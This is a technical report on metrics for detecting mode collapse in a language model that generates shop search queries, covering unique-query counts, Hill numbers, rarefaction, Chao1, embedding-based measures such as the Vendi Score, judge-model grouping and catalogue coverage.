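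Gotelli and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two woodlands of 20 tree species. In the even woodland, every species makes up 5% of the trees. In the uneven one, one species makes up 81% and the other 19 make up 1% each. Two random samples of 20 trees from the even woodland contained 15 and 13 species, while two from the uneven woodland contained 3 and 4. By the formula above, a sample of 500 trees from either woodland would contain about 20 species.

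The shop's 160 queries per category are already too many for a plain count of unique queries to reveal mode collapse clearly. If all ten profiles draw on the same ten running-shoe queries, the expected count is 9.3 at β = 0.05, compared with 10 for the reference model. Among the 16 queries of a single profile, the expected counts are 3.0 and 8.1.

### Weighing queries by how often they appear

Small samples are only one remedy. The shop can also keep all 160 queries and use a measure that takes their frequencies into account.

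The share of the most frequent query is the easiest metric to explain. It rises from 10% for the reference model to 86% at β = 0.05. It depends only on that one query, so it is the same whether the remaining 14% goes to one alternative or to nine. It also runs high in small samples. When 16 samples come from ten equally likely queries, at least one query must appear twice, so the largest share is at least 12.5%, although each query's true share is 10%.

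Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p·log p, uses the frequency of every query, but its logarithmic scale makes changes hard to interpret. If a category goes from 100 equally frequent queries to 50, the entropy falls by only 15%, from 4.61 to 3.91. The effective number of queries, e^H, falls from 100 to 50, so it is the better number to plot.

The effective number belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers. As Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, define it, the Hill number of order q is

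D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 every unique query counts equally, so D₀ is the number of unique queries. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit is e^H. At q = 2 it becomes 1/Σp², the inverse of the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used. As q grows, D_q approaches 1 divided by the share of the most frequent query. At β = 0.05, D₀ is still 10, D₁ is 2.1 and D₂ is 1.4.

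The choice of q can decide which of two checkpoints looks more varied. Suppose one checkpoint writes a favourite query half of the time and divides the other half evenly among 50 rare ones, while another writes eight queries equally often:

| Order | One favourite and 50 rare queries | Eight equal queries |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 51 | 8 |
| q = 1 | 14.1 | 8 |
| q = 2 | 3.9 | 8 |

Chiu and Chao recommend plotting D_q against q. If one sample's curve lies above the other's throughout, that sample is more diverse by every measure in the family. If the curves cross, as they do here, the ranking depends on how much weight rare queries should get. A generator that still produces a long tail of rare queries but has begun to overproduce one query looks diverse at q = 0 but not at q = 2, so a growing gap between the two values is a sign of concentration.

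These measures also depend on sample size, because a sample misses some queries and overstates the frequency of the rest. Ten equally likely queries have a true effective number of 10, but the formula gives about 7 on average when applied to the observed frequencies in 16 samples, and about 9.7 with 160 samples. Gotelli and colleagues report that nearly unbiased estimators exist for q = 2, that statistical corrections can remove most of the bias at q = 1, and that q = 0 is the hardest to estimate. For the shop, a reasonable default is to calculate q = 1 on the category's 160 queries, and to report q = 2 as well where samples are small.

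### Comparing samples of unequal size

The panel fixes the number of samples, but if an independent judge removes poor queries before counting, one checkpoint might keep 155 of its 160 queries and the next only 120. Comparing their unique-query counts directly would favour the first.

Rarefaction solves this by calculating how many different queries a smaller random subset would contain. If a sample has n queries and x of them are copies of a particular query, a subset of size m drawn without replacement misses that query with probability C(n − x, m)/C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The expected count in the subset is therefore

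U_m = U_n − Σ C(n − x, m)/C(n, m)

where U_n is the count in the full sample and the sum runs over the queries in it.

Rarefaction also helps with the large-sample problem. Suppose a collapsed checkpoint generates 200 queries, with the best one appearing 172 times, eight others three times each and one four times. The plain count is 10, the same as for the reference model. Rarefied to m = 20, the count is 3.5. This gives the shop the sensitivity of a small sample without relying on a single draw, because rarefaction averages over all possible subsets of 20 queries.

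According to Gotelli and colleagues, rarefaction requires random, independent samples collected in comparable ways. They suggest at least 20 to 50 individuals per sample, and preferably many more, because all rarefaction curves converge towards one species at very small sample sizes.

As with the error bars, the shop has to account for the similarity between queries from the same profile. Ecologists deal with clumped species by resampling whole plots of land instead of individual plants. The shop can likewise estimate how many different queries three or five of the ten profiles, chosen at random, would produce.

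#### Equal size or equal coverage

Comparing samples of equal size can still understate a difference in diversity. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021), in *A conceptual guide to measuring species diversity*, recommend comparing samples of equal coverage. Coverage here is the total probability of the queries in the sample, and is unrelated to the catalogue. When a generator strongly favours one query, a few draws are enough to cover most of its output, while a varied generator needs many more.

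In the ten-query example, the reference model reaches 87% coverage after about 19 samples, with 8.7 different queries. At β = 0.05, the generator reaches the same coverage after five samples, with 1.7 different queries. At equal coverage, the reference model has therefore produced about five times as many different queries as the generator. It has produced 2.5 times as many after 20 samples each, and almost the same number after 200.

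Shimadzu shows that the two methods can disagree about whether diversity has changed, with one showing a trend and the other showing none. Anyone reporting a rarefied count therefore needs to state which method they used. A shop that fills eight places from 40 queries may find equal size more useful, because it corresponds to what appears on the page. Equal coverage suits a comparison of the generators themselves.

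### Estimating the queries that the sample missed

During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the probability of code elements that had not yet appeared. For queries, their result is

probability of all unseen queries ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of queries that appear exactly once. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) stresses that the derivation makes no assumption about how common or rare the items are. It does assume independent samples. If 20 samples contain two queries that appear once, the estimate is that the next sample has a 10% chance of being a new query. The same approach can re-estimate the probabilities of queries that did appear, but *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that it helps mostly with rare items, so users have to choose a threshold above which they keep the observed frequencies.

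The Chao1 estimator goes further and estimates how many queries exist in total:

Chao1 = U + f₁²/(2f₂)

where U is the observed count and f₂ is the number of queries that appear exactly twice. If no query appears twice, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces the fraction. Suppose 20 samples at β = 0.05 contain the best query 16 times, one query twice and two queries once each. The observed count is 4 and Chao1 gives 4 + 4/2 = 6, against a true total of 10. Chao1 is a lower bound. Gotelli and colleagues explain that it becomes nearly unbiased when the unseen items are about as rare as the ones that appear once.

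Estimates of this type can work on text. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) used random parts of *Hamlet* to predict how many different words the whole play contains. The play has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. With an estimator newer than Chao1, 20% of the text was enough for an accurate answer.

Chao1 is a poor early warning, however, because it estimates the total number of distinct queries the generator can write, which changes late. At β = 0.05 the generator can still write all ten queries, so even a perfect estimate would still be 10. Chao1 is more useful after another measure has fallen. If the effective number has dropped but Chao1 remains high, the missing queries have probably become rare, and sampling at a higher temperature might bring some of them back. If both have dropped, the missing queries may be too improbable to recover that way.

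### A falling ratio in a trained recommender

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, used the simplest measure, the number of different outputs divided by the sample size. They trained a language model to read a person's purchase history and write the title of the next product. Their training algorithm, GRPO, sampled 16 titles for each history. The system blocked tokens that would lead to a title outside the catalogue, so every output was a real product and the counts needed no normalisation.

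With ordinary sampling, the ratio fell sharply during training on both a dataset of industrial products and one of toys. Tan and colleagues plot the decline but do not state the values. They attribute the repeated titles to the small set of valid outputs, which concentrates the model's probability on a few tokens. When they instead generated 24 titles and kept 16, choosing the correct one if it appeared and as many different others as possible, the ratio still fell substantially.

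Their final system uses beam search, which extends several partial titles in parallel and returns 16 different ones. On the industrial dataset, the ranking score NDCG@10 was 0.1044 with ordinary sampling, 0.1122 with the 24-title method and 0.1220 with beam search. The three methods ranked in the same order on the toys dataset. Recommendations were better when the training samples were more varied. However, beam search also changes which titles the model learns from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

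Beam search also makes the ratio useless for monitoring. It always returns distinct outputs, so the ratio is always 1, even if the model gives nearly all of its probability to one title. A shop that trains or serves with beam search has to draw ordinary samples separately to see whether the distribution has narrowed.

The decline is at best suggestive evidence that the ratio can give an early warning. Each purchase history had one correct next product, so a good recommender should concentrate its output to some extent. Tan and colleagues also do not report testing whether the ratio fell before accuracy did.

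### The Copenhagen study of 27 models

The largest application of the effective number to language models concerns factual claims. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They ran each model with and without search results in the prompt. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. They then grouped the claims by meaning, reduced the samples to equal coverage and computed the effective number, e^H, for each topic, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity.

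The most diverse model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these figures it was 15.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results usually had lower coverage than the model samples and Wright and colleagues could not fully equalise the coverage.

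Most model families became more diverse over successive releases, and GPT-5's effective number was more than five times that of GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Smaller models were more diverse than larger ones, and adding search results increased diversity. When Wright and colleagues scored the same responses by average embedding similarity, the differences by model size and search results disappeared, as did most of the improvement over time. In this case at least, counting groups of equivalent claims detected changes that average similarity missed.

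The study compares finished models, so it cannot show whether the effective number falls early in a collapse. It also mixes the two forms of diversity, because the number of responses works out to one per prompt in each setting. A model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt could still score well if its answers to the 200 prompts differed. A shop that took one query from each of 200 shopper profiles would also be unable to detect repetition within a profile.

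### Where counting goes wrong

Every measure above treats any two different queries as equally different. Gotelli and colleagues state this assumption for species, where a woodland of closely related oaks scores the same as one with oaks, maples and pines if the counts match. The assumption fails for queries because two different queries can mean nearly the same thing or be entirely unrelated.

Filler words can make a collapsed category look healthy. Suppose the generator has only three distinct queries left for running shoes but adds "buy", "online", "shop", "deals" or "today" to each. If the resulting 15 queries are equally frequent, the effective number is 15 instead of 3 and the largest share is 7% instead of 33%. Changing q or rarefying the sample does not correct this. The shop can strip a fixed list of filler words during normalisation, but the list must exclude words such as "cheap",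 which may indicate that the shopper wants different products.

Paraphrases are harder to catch, and each one missed adds a spurious item to the count. "Cushioned shoes for long runs" and "soft trainers for distance running" share only the word "for", so no rule about case, order or stems will merge them. Even grouping by meaning misses some. An automated check of Wright and colleagues' groups found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group.

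Most misspellings appear only once, so they do the most damage to estimates of unseen queries. Chiu and Chao studied a similar problem in genetics, where errors in reading DNA create species that don't exist. These errors inflate the number of singletons, the species seen only once. Real and false singletons together can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. Chiu and Chao estimate the true number of singletons from the species seen two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors. A first version of their estimate, for large samples, is 2f₂²/(3f₃), where f₂ and f₃ are the numbers of species seen twice and three times.

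Suppose the 160 running-shoe queries include 50 different ones, of which 30 appear once, six appear twice and four appear three times. Chao1 gives an estimate of 50 + 900/12 = 125 different queries in total. Chiu and Chao's formula suggests that only about six of the 30 queries seen once are genuine, which lowers the observed count to 26 and the Chao1 estimate to 29. The correction assumes that the queries seen two or three times are genuine, so it fails if the generator repeats a misspelling. It could also discard real but rare queries. A spelling corrector avoids some of these problems if it leaves brand names alone.

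Counts can also fall without making the shop's search results worse. If the reference model writes both "trainers" and "running shoes" queries for each of six needs, it has 12 unique queries. After training, the model may use only "running shoes", which halves the count to six. An embedding retriever would probably still return much the same products. A keyword retriever, however, could miss products whose descriptions contain "trainers" but not "running shoes".

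## Measuring how far the queries spread in embedding space

Measures of embedding spread use the distances between the queries' vectors, so unlike counts, they reflect how different two queries are. A paraphrase should add little to the spread, and an unrelated query should add a lot. Whether this works depends on the text encoder, so the shop has to test its encoder before it trusts the measures.

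### From text to distances

A text encoder splits a query into words or parts of words, computes a vector for each and combines them into one vector for the whole query, often by averaging. That vector has 384 numbers in MiniLM-L6-v2, a small public encoder, and 3,072 in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

The shop divides each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. The cosine similarity of queries i and j is then the dot product of their vectors, s_ij = e_i·e_j. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The cosine distance is 1 − s_ij. In two dimensions, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6 and a distance of 0.4.

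The most common measure of spread averages this distance over all pairs. For n queries,

D = 1 − (1/n²)·Σ s_ij

where the sum runs over every i and j, including each query paired with itself. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, use this version. Others leave out the self-pairs, which multiplies D by n/(n − 1). With 160 queries the difference hardly matters, but with 16 it turns 0.75 into 0.80, so the shop should use one version throughout.

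Another option is to measure how far the queries lie from their centroid, c, the average of their vectors. The squared length of c equals the average similarity, (1/n²)·Σ s_ij, so

mean squared distance to the centroid = 1 − |c|² = D

The average cosine distance to the centroid is 1 − |c|, or 1 − √(1 − D). For vectors of length 1, both versions therefore rank any two samples exactly as the mean pairwise distance does. The centroid is faster to compute, and it also separates the two forms of collapse. If every category contributes the same number of queries,

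D for the whole shop = average D within categories + average squared distance from each category's centroid to the shop's centroid

In the earlier example, generator A wrote one fixed query for each of ten categories, and generator B drew from the same ten queries whatever the category. If those queries are orthogonal, D for the whole shop is 0.9 for both generators. All of A's diversity is between categories, while nearly all of B's is within them, because B's category centroids are almost identical in a large sample.

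### The Vendi Score

The Vendi Score converts similarities into an effective number, the same kind of quantity as the effective number of unique queries. To compute it, the shop fills an n × n matrix K with the similarities s_ij, divides every entry by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_n of the result. Each eigenvalue is the share of the sample that lies along one independent direction. The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of probabilities in the entropy formula:

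Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i·log λ_i)

For two queries with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The Vendi Score falls from 2 when the queries are orthogonal to 1 when they are identical. It is 1.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.9, so a close paraphrase counts as about a fifth of an extra query. When all the different queries are orthogonal, the Vendi Score equals the effective number from the raw counts.

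This largely corrects for filler words. In the earlier example, the generator turned three distinct running-shoe queries into 15 by adding "buy", "online" and similar words. Suppose that variants of the same query have a similarity of 0.9 and the three underlying queries are orthogonal. The Vendi Score is then 4.4, compared with an effective number of 15 from the counts. It stays above 3 because the five variants of each query still differ slightly.

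*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to the other Hill numbers, again using eigenvalues in place of probabilities. At order 2, the score is 1/Σλ², or equivalently 1 divided by the average squared similarity. It gives less weight to small differences and equals 3.5 for the filler example.

The score cannot exceed the number of queries or the number of dimensions, and small samples tend to underestimate it. Friedman and Dieng cite a result that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As with counts, the shop should compare only samples of equal size. The score takes little computation because the eigenvalues of a 384 × 384 matrix give the same result as those of the full 6,400 × 6,400 one.

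Friedman and Dieng also point out that random noise would get a high score, so here too an independent judge should remove poor queries before scoring.

### When 20 clusters shrink to four

The measures respond differently to collapse, as an idealised case shows. Suppose the queries form C clusters of equal size, with identical queries within each cluster and orthogonal embeddings between clusters. A random pair, with self-pairs included, falls in the same cluster with probability 1/C, so the average similarity is 1/C and D = 1 − 1/C. Each cluster contributes one eigenvalue of 1/C and the rest are zero, so the entropy is log C and the Vendi Score is C.

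| Clusters | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 |

When the number of clusters falls from 20 to four, the generator loses 80% of its variety. The Vendi Score also falls by 80%, but the mean distance falls by only 21% because most pairs of queries still come from different clusters. The mean distance drops steeply only when two clusters become one.

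In this case the mean distance carries the same information on a compressed scale, because 1/(1 − D) equals C exactly. This conversion fails when clusters are somewhat similar to each other, as they are with real queries. If the similarity between clusters is 0.3, going from 20 clusters to four lowers 1/(1 − D) only from 3.0 to 2.1, but lowers the Vendi Score from 13.4 to 3.6.

Friedman and Dieng found a real example when they compared samples of 2,500 molecules from eight generative models and the original dataset. A hidden Markov model had a mean distance of 0.871, the third highest of the nine samples, but its Vendi Score of 251 was the lowest, and the next lowest was 404. The model had produced many clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters lay far from one another, so the mean distance stayed high.

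A few outliers can also hide a loss. Each one lies far from every other query, so it adds a large distance to n − 1 pairs. Suppose the 160 running-shoe queries cover eight needs, such as wide feet or wet trails, with 20 identical queries each. All of them concern running shoes, so the similarity between needs is 0.7. Training then removes four of the needs. If the generator also starts to produce four stray queries that have nothing to do with running shoes or one another, the results are:

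| Sample of 160 queries | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight needs | 0.263 | 3.0 |
| Four needs | 0.225 | 2.2 |
| Four needs and four stray queries | 0.263 | 2.5 |

Four off-topic queries in 160 are enough to raise the mean distance back to its original value. The Vendi Score also rises, but it stays below its original value. Removing off-topic queries before measuring is the better protection for both metrics.

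The eight needs here have a Vendi Score of only 3.0 because the encoder places them close together. Within a single category, the shop should therefore compare the score with the reference model's, not read it as the number of needs.

### Counting clusters at a fixed threshold

Cluster counts are easier to check because anyone can read the queries in each cluster. The shop chooses a similarity threshold, say 0.85, and links each pair of queries whose similarity exceeds it. The simplest rule puts queries in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them. This can merge different needs, since "trail shoes" may link to "waterproof trail shoes", which may link to "waterproof hiking boots". Complete linkage avoids this by requiring the similarity of every pair in a cluster to exceed the threshold.

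Results can change sharply with the similarity threshold. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives an example from retrieval, in which a query about the acceleration and weight of a Maserati was matched against passages of a Wikipedia article. The query retrieved three passages at a threshold of 0.60, only the most relevant one at 0.65, and none at 0.70, because the best passage had a similarity of 0.697. A team that counts clusters can have the same problem if many of its paraphrases have similarities close to the threshold, so it should repeat the count at a slightly higher and a slightly lower value.

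A plain cluster count, like a plain query count, doesn't account for frequency, so the shop should also compute the effective number of clusters from the cluster sizes. If four clusters contain 148, 4, 4 and 4 of the 160 queries, the plain count is 4 but the effective number is 1.4.

### Distance to the nearest earlier query

The *SeekerGym* benchmark also uses a measure that follows queries in the order in which an agent writes them. An AI agent reads the abstract of a document and writes search queries, step by step, to find all of the document's passages. For each query q_i at step t, Kim and colleagues compute

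diversity(q_i) = 1 − max cos(e(q_i), e(q))

where the maximum runs over all queries q from earlier steps. The result is the distance to the most similar earlier query, and a value near zero means that the agent is repeating itself. They average it over the queries in a step. The first step has no earlier queries, so there they use the pairwise diversity within the step.

The experiments covered six models on 120 Wikipedia articles and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, with three ways of presenting what the agent had done so far. With the raw history of queries and results, diversity dropped sharply over the first few steps and retrieval soon levelled off. With only the unique passages found so far, diversity stayed higher and the agents found more passages. For GPT-oss-20b, the best model in that setting, the share of Wikipedia passages found rose from 30.2% to 42.5%.

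In a third version, the agents also saw where passages were missing from the article. GPT-oss-20b then found 50.8%, although query diversity averaged over the models was about the same as with unique passages alone. New queries are evidently not enough if they don't retrieve the missing material.

The formula itself causes part of the decline over steps. The pool of earlier queries keeps growing, so the nearest one tends to get closer even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. The first step also uses a different formula. Comparisons between the three ways of presenting the history are more reliable because these effects apply to all of them. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the study describes repetition within a search session rather than collapse during training.

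The shop could use the same distance to compare checkpoints, but it should measure from each reference query to its nearest new query. If a checkpoint has kept four of the eight running-shoe needs, that distance is 0 for half of the reference queries and 0.3 for the other half, an average of 0.15. Measuring from the new queries to the reference queries would give an average of 0, because every new query has an identical match in the reference model's sample. The shop can also list the reference queries with the largest distances, which are the ones that the generator has probably stopped producing.

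### Tests of the measures themselves

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, proposed a way to test diversity metrics. They created sets of text whose diversity they could control, for example by asking crowd workers to write with high or low diversity of content, and checked whether each metric followed. People judged diversity of content substantially better than the automatic metrics did. Changing decoding settings such as temperature mostly altered the wording and left the meaning alone. A metric that responds to temperature may therefore be measuring variety of phrasing. (Mathematics models show a similar gap between varied phrasing and varied approaches.)

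Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used a language model's ratings to test metrics on sentences about everyday situations. The model's ratings agreed with those of expert annotators 80.6% of the time. They are therefore a usable but imprecise standard, since a metric could score lower because it is right where the model is wrong.

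*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic test of embedding measures so far. It compared 21 of them on sets of 10,000 items, both simulated vectors and sentences from Wikipedia. Each series of sets changed one property in five steps: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how many broader domains the topics came from. The paper then checked whether each measure put the five sets in the right order.

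Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but its average rank correlation with the true order roughly halved on real sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which builds a graph from the embeddings and summarises its structure, did best on sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi Score reached 0.77, and Su and colleagues name it as the next choice when no single property matters most. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so the shop cannot tell from a fall in any measure whether needs have disappeared or become rarer.

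The ranking supports using the Vendi Score over mean distance for the shop, but the test conditions differed from those of a probe panel. Wikipedia sentences are longer than most queries, the sets had far more than 160 items, and the test checked only the order of the scores, not their size. For detecting a loss of topics, Su and colleagues recommend the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour, among other measures. This average would fail on a collapsing generator because, if every query has an exact duplicate, it is zero whether there are 20 clusters or four.

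Graph Entropy also grows with sample size and is harder to interpret as a number of queries. A team that keeps its sample size fixed could still compute both with the same group's *emb-diversity* package, which includes all the measures tested.

### What makes the readings unreliable

Some encoders place all texts in a narrow region of the space, so even unrelated ones have high similarity. Su and colleagues list this property, called anisotropy, among the possible distortions of their own results. It may be especially troublesome for short queries from one shop, which share much of their vocabulary. The cluster example shows the effect if the similarity between different clusters is above zero:

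| Similarity between clusters | Mean distance, 20 clusters → 4 | Vendi Score, 20 clusters → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 → 0.75 | 20 → 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 → 0.53 | 13.4 → 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 2.8 → 1.8 |

Losing 16 clusters lowers the Vendi Score from 20 to 4 with an ideal encoder, but only from 2.8 to 1.8 with a poor one. It often helps to subtract the average vector of a large, fixed set of queries from each embedding and rescale the result to length 1. The shop has to compute that average once and use it for every checkpoint, because recomputing it would shift the scale.

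Encoders can also miss distinctions that matter to the shop. "Stability running shoes" and "neutral running shoes" suit different runners, but a general-purpose encoder may treat them as near-synonyms because they share two words and appear in similar texts. If it does, embedding spread will barely change when the generator drops one of them. Su and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch, using an encoder designed to capture writing style, and found that no measure could track topic diversity.

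Query length is another source of error. If training turns "trail shoes" and "marathon shoes" into "best trail shoes for men online" and "best marathon shoes for men online", the shared words pull the vectors together and spread falls, even though the queries still cover both needs. Very short texts may also carry too little meaning for reliable similarities, which is why Kim and colleagues excluded articles with many short passages from their benchmark. The shop should plot average query length beside the spread and, if the length changes, compare queries of similar length.

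Scores from different encoder versions can't be compared, even if the new version is better. With the first encoder Su and colleagues used, mean pairwise distance was weak at tracking both the number of topics and their balance. With one replacement it became reasonable at both, and with another it became strong on balance but stayed weak on the number of topics. The shop should keep using one version and, if it has to change, embed all stored queries again. An outside service might change its encoder without notice, which the shop could detect by embedding the same 100 queries at every checkpoint and comparing the vectors with the originals.

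### Testing the encoder on known pairs

The shop can find out how well an encoder suits its queries by testing it on pairs whose relationship it already knows:

1. For each of several categories, collect pairs of paraphrases and pairs of queries that express different needs within that category. Comparing running shoes with kitchen knives would be too easy.
2. Include difficult pairs of both types: paraphrases with few words in common, and different needs with most words in common, such as "running shoes for wide feet" and "running shoes for narrow feet".
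3. Have two people label the pairs independently and remove those on which they disagree.
4. Compute the similarity of each pair, then the probability that a random paraphrase pair is more similar than a random different-need pair. A value of 0.5 means the encoder is guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.
5. Build samples of 160 queries that cover eight, four, two and one known needs, and check that each measure falls at every step by more than its sampling error.
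6. Reword the queries without changing the needs, and check that the measures stay nearly the same.

Steps 5 and 6 matter most because they test the measure the shop will use as well as the encoder. Friedman and Dieng ran a similar check with 500 sentences drawn from one to ten genres. The Vendi Score rose with every added genre, even with a simple similarity based on shared words, and tracked the number of genres more closely than mean distance did.

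The pair similarities also help to set the clustering threshold. Suppose the test gives these results:

| Threshold | Paraphrase pairs above it | Different-need pairs above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 92% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 74% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 21% | 1% |

Even a 1% error rate can merge separate needs into one cluster. If eight needs have five phrasings each, there are 700 pairs of phrasings from different needs, and 1% of them is seven false links. Under the chain rule, seven links can join all eight needs. At a threshold of 0.95, nearly four-fifths of paraphrase pairs stay unlinked. An encoder with results like these is unsuitable for counting clusters in this category, although the Vendi Score may still pass step 5.

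### Having a judge model group the queries

The shop can also ask a language model to group queries that express the same need, rather than relying on distances. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study whether an AI assistant's memory of a user narrows its answers. It sampled ten answers per request, and a judge model put answers in the same class if reading one after the other would add little value for the user. It then counted the classes and computed the class entropy, H, which is the Shannon entropy of the classes' shares of the answers. Because H uses base-2 logarithms, the effective number of classes is 2^H.

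One request was to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. Without memory, one model named the cellist Yo-Yo Ma in seven of ten answers and three other musicians once each, giving four classes, an entropy of 1.36 bits and an effective number of 2.6. The user had once praised the guitarist Pat Metheny. With four of the five memory systems, the model named Metheny in all ten answers, so the entropy fell to zero. Across six models and 1,000 requests, the five systems reduced the average number of classes by 25.0% and class entropy by 34.1% compared with no memory.

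To validate the judge, two people grouped 100 sets of ten answers by hand. Tan, Sun and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to measure agreement, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. The two people scored 0.843 with each other, and the judge scored slightly lower with them, at 0.762 and 0.791. Search queries might be harder to group, since a few words give less evidence of what the user wants than a full answer does.

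*Improving Item Discoverability in e-Commerce Search via Related Intent Generation* (Xin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies search queries at Instacart, which is a closer match in subject, but its validation is weaker. It describes a system that suggests related products. For the query "milk", the system might write the heading "breakfast essentials with milk" and search for instant oatmeal and cold cereal. A GPT-5 judge gave each set of five search terms a pass or fail for diversity, depending on whether the terms covered distinct needs or were near-duplicates. It also judged each term's novelty, meaning whether the term went beyond restating the original query.

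On popular queries, GPT-5.1 passed the diversity check 96.8% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the existing system based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 89.4% for a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-5.1. The smaller model had the highest novelty of the three, at 91.1%, so its terms were further from the original query but repeated one another more often.

Xin and colleagues compared the judge with the majority view of three experts on 50 examples. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 for the relevance of the search terms and 0.84 for their novelty. They report no F1 score for diversity, the metric that matters most for detecting collapse. They acknowledge that the judge came from the same model family as GPT-5.1 and may have favoured its style.

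A pass/fail score is too coarse to track a gradual decline, because a set with one repeated need and a set with four could both fail. Class entropy is more informative. The definition of a distinct need also has to be clear in advance. For "cranberry juice", the older Instacart system suggested orange, apple, grape, pineapple and mango juice. These count as five different products or five versions of one idea, depending on what the page is for.

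It is better for the shop to write a list of needs for each category once, from the reference model's queries and the search logs, and have the judge assign each new query to a need on the list or to "other". If the judge invented new groups at each checkpoint, it might separate "trail shoes" from "off-road shoes" one week and merge them the next, making the results hard to compare. With a fixed list, the effective number of needs is comparable across checkpoints as long as the judge and its prompt also stay the same. If "other" begins to grow, people should read those queries, since they could be new needs or nonsense.

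## Measuring how much of the catalogue the queries reach

Shoppers care more about the products the queries return than about the queries, which many sites never display. Catalogue coverage measures the variety of those products as the share of retrievable products that appear in the top results of at least one generated query. If "cushioned shoes for long runs" and "soft trainers for distance running" return the same 20 products, the second query adds nothing to coverage, even though its wording is different.

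The idea comes from the evaluation of recommender systems. A recommender that suggests the same best-sellers to everyone can be accurate for most users but never show them the rest of the catalogue, so researchers also report the share of items that it recommends to at least one user. The products that generated queries reach also depend on the retriever, so the shop has to use the same retriever for every measurement.

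### Running the queries through a frozen retriever

For each category and checkpoint, the shop goes through four steps:

1. Save one copy of the search index and fix the retriever's version, its settings and any filters, such as those for stock or price.
2. Run each of the category's 160 sampled queries and keep the top k products, with k = 20 as on the category page.
3. Merge the 160 lists and count each product once.
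4. Divide by M, the number of products that the queries could have reached.

If R(q) is the set of top-k products for query q, then

coverage = |R(q₁) ∪ R(q₂) ∪ … ∪ R(q_n)| / M

Several choices of M are reasonable. Suppose the shop stocks 600 running shoes. When it runs a year of real shoppers' queries through the same retriever, 480 of the shoes appear in at least one top 20. The generated queries reach 240 of those 480.

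| Denominator M | Size | Coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 50,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Category | 600 | 40% | 80% |
| Products that real queries retrieve | 480 | 50% | 100% |
| Budget of queries × k | 3,200 | 7.5% | 15% |

Dividing by the whole catalogue makes sense only for queries from the whole shop, since running-shoe queries should not retrieve tents. The running-shoe category is a better denominator, but it includes 120 shoes that may never reach a top 20, perhaps because their descriptions are poor. Dividing by the 480 shoes that real queries retrieve avoids this problem. The queries in a longer search log would retrieve more shoes, however, so the shop should choose the list once and keep it unchanged. It should also report separately any shoes that only the generated queries retrieve, because counting them could push coverage above 100%.

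Dividing by the budget of queries × k, the total number of places in all the lists, shows how many places go to repeats. This measure has the same flaw as the ratio of unique queries to samples, because its highest possible value would halve with 320 queries instead of 160. It is most useful when the budget is fixed, as on a page with a set number of places.

The choice of denominator hardly matters when comparing checkpoints. If the number of shoes the queries reach falls from 240 to 120, all four versions fall by half. The denominator does matter when the shop compares categories or wants to know whether 240 is a good result.

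The shop can also merge the lists for one shopper profile or for the whole panel. As with query counts, the panel's total can reveal across-input collapse that the category totals miss.

### Different words, the same products

Suppose an early checkpoint writes 100 different running-shoe queries that cover eight needs, and the queries for each need find a separate set of 30 shoes. A later checkpoint also writes 100 different queries, but all of them paraphrase "best cushioned running shoes". Each query returns the same 18 shoes plus two that vary among 12 others. Later still, ten of the 100 queries drift off topic, to products such as tents and kitchen knives, and each of those ten returns 20 products that no other query finds.

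| Checkpoint | Different queries | Products reached | Relevant products reached | Relevant coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight needs | 100 | 240 | 240 | 50% |
| Paraphrases of one need | 100 | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| Paraphrases and ten off-topic queries | 100 | 230 | 30 | 6% |

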